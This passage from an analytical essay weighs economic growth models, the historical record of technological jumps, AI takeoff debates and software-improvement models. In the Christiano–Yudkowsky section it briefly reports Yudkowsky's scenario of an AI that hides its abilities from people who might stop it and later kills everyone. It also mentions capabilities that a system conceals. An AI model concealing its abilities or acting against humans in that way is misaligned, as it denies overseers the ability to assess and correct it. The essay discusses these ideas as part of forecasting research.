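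A recent refit suggests that the equation also described less of the past than von Foerster and his colleagues thought. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and plotted one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola like von Foerster's into a straight line that falls to zero. The points fell close to such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and that line reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, which would have led to only about 0.8 billion people today. After 2000 the points bent away from zero.

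Yakovenko then made his own forecast, in which population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. By October 2026, it was already around 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Part of the gap may come from the data, since DeGeurin cites the United Nations, whose recent figures run slightly higher than the World Bank series Yakovenko used. Even so, a curve can fit three centuries closely and still be a doubtful guide to the next few years.

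### The broken loop

In 2019 the essayist Scott Alexander gave an explanation of what went wrong, crediting most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so a better way of growing food led to more people rather than richer people. More people had more ideas, including about growing food, so the next increase came sooner.

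This loop broke around 1960. Families had fewer children than they could afford, so extra output raised incomes without a matching increase in population. Machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing workers but couldn't invent anything. The world economy kept growing, but its growth stopped accelerating.

AI could repair the loop by giving people a way to turn money into researchers. A company would spend its profits on more AI systems, and their discoveries would bring in money to buy still more. Alexander thinks this could restart hyperbolic growth even if the systems were not much smarter than people, since the number of people mattered in the original loop too.

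Standard growth theory supports the logic. Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it triples all four, and output rises ninefold to 36.

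The economist Robert Solow avoided this runaway growth in his influential models of the 1950s by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes. If those inputs matter enough, they limit how fast the rest can grow. On this view, falling birth rates made labour such a limit, and AI might remove it.

For that to happen, AI has to replace people throughout the loop. If a person still has to run each clinical trial or approve each design, the supply of those people limits growth. The AI systems also need chips, electricity and laboratories, and their owners have to keep reinvesting the proceeds. Roodman notes that his models assume fixed rates of reinvestment and ignore the delay before an innovation spreads. He thinks these delays would prevent infinite output but could still allow enormous growth.

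The diagnosis is also incomplete, because the number of researchers kept growing as births fell. Davidson used a figure of 4.3 percent a year for the United States, about twice as fast as world population has ever grown. If more researchers were enough to speed up growth, growth should have accelerated. Alexander argues that it didn't because people made the easiest discoveries first. Thorstad cites an estimate that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going.

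American income per person has grown at a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. That steady growth began well over a century before the loop supposedly broke, and it continued while American population growth fell to a quarter of its earlier rate. Falling birth rates help to explain why total output stopped accelerating, but not why income per person in a leading economy had settled into steady growth so much earlier.

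Research can get harder without stopping the loop. Roodman's model includes a number for how much past discoveries help (positive) or hinder (negative) the next one. His example economy stays unstable, tending to explode or decay, unless that number falls below −9. American data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3. But this result assumes that every input, including labour, responds to the size of the economy, so it supports Alexander's argument only if AI can stand in for the missing people.

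### Roodman's random shocks

Von Foerster's curve has no room for accidents such as plagues and wars. Roodman added them, and he modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate than a count of people. Roughly, his equation is:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock

*Y* is gross world product, *s* sets the strength of the feedback, and *δ* covers steady losses such as worn-out equipment. *B* matters most, because growth is exponential on average if it is zero and can explode if it is above zero. Roodman's preferred estimate of *B*, from data going back to 10,000 BCE, is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy makes the feedback term about 46 percent larger.

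A shock in this model affects everything after it. If an epidemic delays one invention, it also delays the inventions that would have followed. Roodman simulated alternative histories from the same starting point. In one, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not exploded by 5000 CE.

When Roodman's model starts from the actual economy of 2019, its median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Other versions of the output data give 2041 or 2060, and population data alone give 2175. The model puts the chance of never having an explosion at about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make one possible but not nearly certain.

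That last figure is the chance of no explosion if the equation is correct. Roodman's own tests show that the equation misses important things, so the figure is not a reliable forecast. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data before a given date and checked how surprising the next observation was. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicts. So growth sped up more abruptly during the industrial revolution than a smooth trend with shocks would suggest, and has since been slower and steadier.

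The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later. When Roodman ended his preferred data series in 2000, the median predicted date was 2031, 31 years away. When he extended the series to 2019, the median moved to 2047, still 28 years away.

Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and he accepts that it could collapse instead of booming. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output rose explosively as before, then fell to zero when the resources ran out.

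### Hanson's growth modes

The surprises around the industrial revolution would make sense if economic growth sped up in steps. Robin Hanson proposed this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He modelled two million years of world output as a few periods of exponential growth, or modes, each with a fixed doubling time. A new way of life begins as a small part of the economy, grows faster than the rest, and eventually determines the growth rate of the whole. His preferred model has three modes, and he added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

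| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

If the next growth mode is faster by one of the factors in the last column, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later version of the paper, Hanson says more cautiously that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days rather than years within the next century.

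The timing is much less certain. Hanson first assumed that the industrial mode would multiply output by as much as hunting or farming had. That assumption put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, and both years had passed when he published the revision. Using brain growth as the guide gave 2072, and another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. All these dates are based on two or three earlier transitions, one of which is a change in animal anatomy that may have nothing to do with economics.

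Hanson also tested his approach using only data up to 1900. A version with four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, and it put the dominance of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020.

The years since 2000 provide another test, which the preferred version fails. In 2020, when industry is predicted to overtake farming, the formula averages the two modes' growth rates, giving a doubling time of about twelve and a half years. Roodman's data show that output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. If the industrial mode is slower than Hanson estimated, his method predicts a slower next mode too, though still a very fast one. Tripling his industrial doubling time of 6.3 years would lengthen the next mode's predicted doubling time from 1–2 weeks to about 4–7 weeks.

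### Can ancient data separate the two accounts?

Roodman's smooth acceleration and Hanson's steps both rely on very poor estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace these estimates to their sources. An influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer found that population growth had risen in proportion to population over the very long run. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

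Garfinkel found "very little empirical support" for a hyperbolic trend running from the start of farming to the twentieth century. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that could have been a single transition between two very different kinds of economy. When he fitted population data up to 1700, he could not rule out plain exponential growth, although he gave this result little weight because the data were so bad.

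Christiano replied in the comments, conceding that the estimates for the first 1,500 years AD were too noisy to show whether growth had already sped up before modern times. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, growth at that rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it about 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, growth at that slower rate implies about a hundredfold increase over the earlier 10,000 years. Christiano found that far more plausible, and it requires no acceleration.

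Christiano still preferred the smooth account. A model with several separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The data after 1500 are more reliable, and they show growth speeding up over several centuries. Garfinkel answered that a long and messy transition from farming to industry would produce much the same pattern. He also stressed how many things changed with industry, including energy sources, education, political institutions and organised research. Christiano thought that so many changes made a sudden jump harder to explain, since something would have to cause them all at the same time.

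In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether *B* equals 1, as Kremer found, when any value above zero leads to a singularity. This is a fair point about the mathematics. But Garfinkel's fit up to 1700 allowed values from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which include zero, and better equations can't make up for the missing census data.

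Garfinkel's conclusion seems right for the period before about 1500. The evidence shows that growth is much faster now than in the ancient world, but not whether the growth rate rose gradually or in a few large steps. The online essay *A note on historical economic growth* uses the accelerating trend in a larger argument about this century, but it too calls the fit reasonable "though ambiguous".

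### What each account implies for the next transition

If growth is naturally hyperbolic, the steady decades since the 1960s are the exception, and acceleration should return once something restores the feedback loop. People would probably have some warning, because growth would pass through 5 and 10 percent a year before going higher. By Christiano's rule of thumb, the wait for the next big acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time. With a doubling time of 19 years, that suggests an acceleration some time this century, though he adds that decades of slower growth have also made stagnation more likely.

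If history moves in steps, the current mode may continue at its present pace for a long time. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that growth would then be slower than on the hyperbolic account until a new mode arrived, and might be much faster afterwards. The new mode could also arrive with very little warning. In Hanson's illustration, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent in 2040 and first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the rate by 6 percent (4 percent growth would become 4.24 percent). By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

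The two accounts overlap if the new growth mode starts in one sector. Christiano describes an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the total, it is adding more than 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later more than 10. Growth in the total would seem to change suddenly, even though the sector had been growing exponentially at a steady rate for years. Hanson found a precedent in scientific journals, whose number was doubling about every 15 years by 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. He also warned that most fast-growing sectors slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them.

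If the industrial revolution was a one-off event, as Garfinkel thinks possible, the long record provides no pattern to extend, because one transition can't show how often transitions happen. The case for an intelligence explosion would then have to rest mainly on what AI can do, not on economic history.

The historical record counts against assuming, as many people do without noticing, that the growth rates of the last century are permanent. Those rates are very unusual by historical standards, whichever account is right. Christiano sums up what he takes from history as "maybe, maybe not", which he considers a large change from expecting the future to resemble the recent past.

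Thorstad draws a more sceptical lesson from von Foerster. Even if machine intelligence is growing at an accelerating rate now, proponents of an intelligence explosion must give reasons to expect the acceleration to continue through many orders of magnitude.

The total increase from hyperbolic growth depends heavily on when the growth leaves the curve. In 1960, doomsday was 67 years away, and population stayed near the curve until about 1993, roughly half of that time. Each doubling on a hyperbola takes half the remaining time, so following the curve halfway to its end produces one doubling. A thousandfold increase requires following it 99.9 percent of the way. If AI progress also left its curve about halfway, machines would become about twice as capable, by whatever measure had been growing, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

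## How often does technology jump ahead of its trend?

Economic history contains too few transitions to show how often growth changes abruptly, but individual technologies offer many more cases, some with good records. Between 2015 and 2020 the research group AI Impacts searched these records for discontinuities, meaning jumps that put a measured quantity many years ahead of its earlier trend. Anyone who predicts a sudden leap in AI has to explain why AI is different if such jumps are rare, but not if they are common.

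### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts converted every jump into years of progress so that it could compare different technologies, such as bridges and bombs. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of its trend.

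AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. The researchers recorded jumps to more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend and called those of more than a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 32 percent of the trends had at least one such jump.

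The first transatlantic telegraph cable was one of the ten. Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, which was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages. It worked for only about a month, and a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Nuclear weapons made a bigger jump. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion of a given size, so a graph of cost might show no jump.

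We can't tell from these figures how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They started with about ninety suggestions, gathered by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. This search favored technologies that had jumped, so AI Impacts treats the 32 percent as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Even in this sample, the average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or 1 percent in a decade.

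The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher expected to continue. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for another forty years. It was about 400 years early if we extrapolate the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships exponentially. But their growth was closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

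Some jumps come from steady progress that the main trend doesn't include. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the first non-stop transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as the best ocean liners a few years later, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Over the next 16 years, aircraft gained speed and range. Once they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed for the crossing, all the gains in speed appeared in the transatlantic speed record at once. The 1919 flight was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

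### Many small pieces or a few large ones

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would advance through many small innovations or a few large ones. Both expected enormous change, and Hanson's growth modes implied an economy that could double in weeks. But Hanson thought innovations came from many people, each building on the others' work. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with the industrial revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and then railways, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. If AI develops like that, one project would struggle to get far ahead, because it would have to outdo everyone else's combined work.

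Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could outweigh small improvements. In his view, once a team had human-like AI, more hardware and the AI's own abilities could make it superintelligent in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. By Astral Codex Ten's rough count, the number of neurons quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, then quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, while the second brought language, mathematics and spaceships. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he inferred that a fairly small change to a chimp-like brain can produce many new abilities at once. AI developers might come across a similar change.

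Hanson attributed human success mainly to culture. People can copy one another's inventions and pass them on, so many small improvements accumulated over tens of thousands of years. On this account, a person who grew up alone would not be much more formidable than a chimp. The fossil record contains only one such transition, so it can't easily settle whether he is right. Even if he is, AI progress may not be slow, because one machine can copy in seconds what another has learned.

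The later history of AI partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday facts into a computer by hand. Language models instead learned such facts from text with one general method, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas can account for most of an AI's ability. But they needed a large part of the internet to learn from, as Hanson would expect if a capable mind consists largely of accumulated knowledge.

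### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's answer

Christiano restated the case for gradual change in a 2018 essay, which he and Yudkowsky later debated section by section (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He reasoned that before anyone can build an incredibly powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that affects the world almost as much. Developers have strong reasons to build and use the weaker AI as soon as they can, so AI should transform the economy before it becomes superintelligent.

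He also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, several times the recent rate. Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be slow, and Astral Codex Ten puts his probability of a fast one at about one third.

He answered the example of human evolution by arguing that chimps do not survive by doing science, so natural selection did not favor even easy changes that would have made them better at it. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to have a sales department. When it finally hires one, sales leap. Competing AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy improvement for long.

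Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly worse predecessor but denied that the predecessor would have nearly as much effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first powered aeroplane, but they did not fly 80 percent slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. He also cited DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which far surpassed earlier programs although most of its technology already existed.

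Christiano replied that AlphaGo could jump ahead of the trend because few people had been investing in the problem. With hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, he expected companies to fill such gaps. This argument is reasonable for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but it applies less well to abilities that nobody is looking for or that a system conceals.

Yudkowsky also doubted that world output would give any warning. Regulators might keep AI out of construction, medicine and transport even after it was good enough to work there. An AI that expected people to stop it might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. In his main scenario, the economy grows by about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, but the result would come too late to serve as a warning.

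Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a prediction that would separate their views. Yudkowsky expected steady progress until a sudden break, so the two expected much the same thing for the years before it.

### Continuous progress can be very fast

A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still happen very quickly. World output on a hyperbolic curve could double in four years, then in two, then in one, growing eightfold in seven years without a jump.

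*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that the test also allows a sudden surge caused by a steadily growing automated sector. The paper treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and it assumes that AI output triples every year. The table follows this model with human output growing by 3 percent a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total, rounded | Growth over the previous year |
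|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | 4% |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and again in the fifth, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. But at the end of year 1, AI produces only 4 percent of output, and growth of 6 percent would look like a good year. Four years later the economy is more than four times as large.

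If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the economy would fail Christiano's test, even though AI output would still be growing at a constant rate. The test therefore measures the speed of a takeoff more than its smoothness. Speed matters to a government that wants time to react, because smooth growth can still be too fast to leave enough.

### AI's own record

The research organisation Epoch AI merges many AI benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score then rose along a nearly straight line, at 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models had been improving by 6 points a year.

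The index therefore shows a change of pace but no large jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, a few months earlier, and estimates that progress became about 90 percent faster. Older technologies show similar changes. Grace counted 15 trends out of 38 in which the rate of progress changed fairly sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggests expecting faster progress after a jump, though she made only a quick check.

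In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's new model, a score of 174, while the trend implied about 168. A score of 174 was at the top of the range that Epoch expected to contain nine out of ten new records. In June the best score had been 162.5, almost exactly on the trend, so the top score rose about twice as fast as usual over those five months. This might be the start of a steeper trend, but one or two unusually good models could produce the same pattern.

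Six points is about five months of progress at the earlier rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts required before it recorded a jump. But that threshold suits slow-moving technologies better than AI, which could change radically without ever jumping ten years ahead of its trend. Ten years of progress at the current rate would be 140 points, and the entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2 was about 48.

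### The 2026 burst in mathematics

Research mathematics changed much more abruptly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

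An older estimate suggests how unusual this is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures on Wikipedia had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after being proposed. At that rate, about one problem in 300 would be solved in six months. The comparison is rough because the two lists differ, but it suggests that problems were solved almost a hundred times as fast as usual.

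Some of the results came within days of each other. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists a 30-year-old conjecture settled on 23 July, the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture settled on 30 July, and ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August. Each of the ten solved or made substantial progress on a problem that had been stuck for at least a decade, and the computing for each cost about $2,000 at public prices.

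Steady improvement can produce a burst like this because open problems are the ones left after mathematicians have solved the easier ones. As AI improved from school exercises to graduate work, it was solving problems that already had answers, so its progress added nothing to the count of resolved conjectures. The count began to rise once AI could do things that mathematicians working on open conjectures had not managed. Aircraft similarly improved for 16 years before they affected the transatlantic speed record.

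The burst is sharper if many problems are about equally hard. Suppose the difficulties of 100 open problems follow a bell curve with an average of 180 points on the capabilities index and a standard deviation of 7. An AI at 166 could solve about 2 of them. If it improves by 14 points a year, it can solve about 16 after six months, 50 after a year and 84 after eighteen months. These difficulties are invented, but they show that the number of solved problems can rise sharply while capability rises in a straight line. The pace cannot last on a fixed list because the AI soon runs out of problems.

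More effort probably contributed too. Many problems had received little attention for years, and now a company could attempt one for about $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Any unreported failures would affect estimates of the share of open problems AI can now solve, though the proofs would be no less valid.

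If the six months count as a single data point, progress on the 100 problems was more than thirty years ahead of its earlier pace, which AI Impacts would call a moderate jump. The capabilities index was about five months ahead of its trend at the end of the same period. Christiano was right that a broad measure of AI capability would rise fairly smoothly, but a smooth measure can hide sudden changes in what AI can do, as Yudkowsky said.

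Someone who watched only the index could not have predicted the burst, because nobody knew what score an AI would need to solve famous conjectures. Yudkowsky had made this objection years earlier, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. He wrote that people could use trend lines to predict sudden changes if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets.

The same change has not happened in other kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If the thresholds for different kinds of work are far apart, AI may transform fields one after another, each in a burst. An intelligence explosion depends especially on the threshold for AI research.

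### How the base rate depends on the comparison

The AI Impacts data give very different base rates depending on which trends we think resemble AI. The table shows the share of trends in each group with at least one jump, robust or not, of more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. The groups overlap.

| Reference class | Number of trends | Share with a large jump |
|---|---|---|
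| All trends in the study | 38 | 39% |
| Single features of products, such as the size of ships | 16 | 69% |
| Basic technical quantities, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 38% |
| How well products do their main job | 6 | 0% |
| AI, measured by chess ratings and image recognition | 2 | 0% |

A forecaster could start from 69 percent if they think of AI capability as a product feature, or from zero if they think of it as overall performance. The period covered matters as much. The 32 percent figure for large, robust jumps covers the whole recorded history of a trend, which is sometimes thousands of years. In the same data, the chance in a typical decade is only 1 percent, so using 32 percent as the chance of a jump in AI over the next ten years makes the estimate about thirty times too high.

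There are even more possible comparisons outside this dataset. Christiano prefers to compare AI with chess programs, ships and the world economy, which mostly improved gradually. Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, the first aeroplane and the origin of humans. Astral Codex Ten calls this exchange "reference class tennis" and parodies it as a contest of superficial comparisons.

It is better to ask what caused the jumps and whether AI shares those causes. Grace suggests several reasons nuclear weapons arrived so abruptly. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. AI differs on each of these points. Companies have known for years that better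 AI would be valuable, they already spend heavily on it, and they test every new model against the last. A sudden jump in overall capability therefore seems less likely than the history of nuclear weapons would suggest.

Grace's remaining reason is that a nuclear explosion requires a critical mass, and AI may have an equivalent. In Yudkowsky's example, a nuclear reaction dies away if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, but keeps growing in an almost identical pile where each produces 1.001. Automated AI research could cross a similar threshold if each improvement began to speed up further research by more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slowed it down.

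## When would self-improvement run away?

If AI does AI research, every improvement in AI adds to the research workforce. Each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. Self-improvement runs away if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists compare these two rates with a number called *r*, and a small change in *r* can turn an explosion into a slowdown.

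### The basic model

The simplest model tracks software efficiency, which is how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. If a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, doubling its software efficiency lets it run 2,000 on the same chips. The model assumes AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so it covers only the software loop.

Efficiency rises with cumulative research, meaning all the research anyone has done on the software so far. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used *r* for the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, so *r* is 1 if efficiency also doubles and 2 if it quadruples.

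When *r* is 2, a single doubling of efficiency takes a 41 percent increase in cumulative research, because two such increases make a doubling (1.41 × 1.41 = 2). Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the work takes only 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. For any value of *r*, the research needed grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) while the workforce grows by a factor of 2, which gives:

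length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At exactly 1, the difficulty and the workforce grow at the same pace, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes less time than the last if the value is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold | Time to reach infinity |
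|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 7.2 years | 22.9 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 3.8 years | 5.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Solomonoff's model of computing speed, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is an extreme case. It assumes that research never gets harder, which makes *r* infinite.

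A small error in *r* can greatly change the long-run forecast. If *r* is measured as 1, give or take 10 percent, efficiency might become infinite in about eight years or never. Raising *r* from 1.1 to 1.2 nearly halves the time to infinity. Early growth is less sensitive, since a thousandfold increase takes about four years at 1.1 and about seven at 0.9. Showing that *r* is slightly below 1 would therefore rule out infinite efficiency, but not growth that most institutions would struggle to keep up with.

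The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model underlies much of this work, separated two effects that together determine *r*. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, so twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. Later ideas are also harder to find. If research output rises with the number of researchers to the power *λ*, and falls with existing efficiency at a rate *β*, then *r* is *λ*/*β*. The table assumes no duplication (*λ* = 1). Duplication leaves the threshold at 1 but delays the explosion. With *λ* at 0.6 and *r* still at 1.2, efficiency would take 7.5 years to become infinite instead of 4.6. (Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the power in the growth equation, which equals 2 − 1/*r* in the notation used here when there is no duplication.)

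Forethought's researchers estimate *r* at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and progress would soon stall. At the top, efficiency would become infinite in about 15 months. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models.

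Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Nobody at Forethought forecasts that efficiency would become infinite.

Ord points out that a model like this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. It shows how a company could come to run a million copies of a competent researcher, but it doesn't show how the company could build a better researcher. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence whenever that was more productive.

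### Bostrom's faster model

Bostrom's 2014 model is far more explosive, with intelligence doubling in 7.5 months and becoming infinite at 18 months. A constant *r* fits both dates only if it is about 4.5, which is above Forethought's range. With the same first doubling and an *r* of 1.2, intelligence would take almost six years to become infinite.

Thorstad explains the reasoning behind the model. Bostrom calculated the speed at which intelligence grows by dividing "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving a system, by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If a machine's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. For intelligence to reach infinity at a definite date, each further unit has to take less effort as the machine improves, or the machine's effort has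 to rise faster than its intelligence.

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, if the first human-level AI were a computer emulation of a human brain, engineers could soon make it run faster by simplifying the parts that didn't need so much detail. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might be quick, but notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns from them. A few easy gains just after a breakthrough are a poor reason to expect recalcitrance to stay low through many orders of magnitude of improvement.

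### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and bite easily, and those left are deeper and warier. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

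The best-known example is chip research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, according to a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the subject itself has few easy discoveries left, no matter who studies it.

Proponents can accept all of this, because they already assume in their model that research gets harder. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 78 percent more research than the last. Self-improvement still accelerates because each doubling also increases the workforce by 100 percent.

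Bloom's figure for chips even supports the proponents' case. Chip makers kept Moore's law going while their research became eighteen times less productive, so they must have been doing about eighteen times as much research by the end. That is just over four doublings of research. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or more than 21 times. Dividing 21 by 4 gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. On this account, progress in chips did not run away, because people were still doing most of the research and better chips did not increase the number of researchers.

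Thorstad answers that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. But workforce growth compounds too, and with a constant *r* above 1 it always outpaces the decline. His argument therefore works only if *r* falls as AI improves.

*r* will probably fall at some point. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, and some parts of it may already be close to their limits. If *r* started at 1.2 and dropped well below 1 after ten doublings, efficiency would grow a thousandfold in about three years, and then its growth would slow. That would be a large jump in AI, but it might fall short of the sustained growth that Thorstad argues against.

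Chalmers defended the opposite assumption, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer with only a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, who could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

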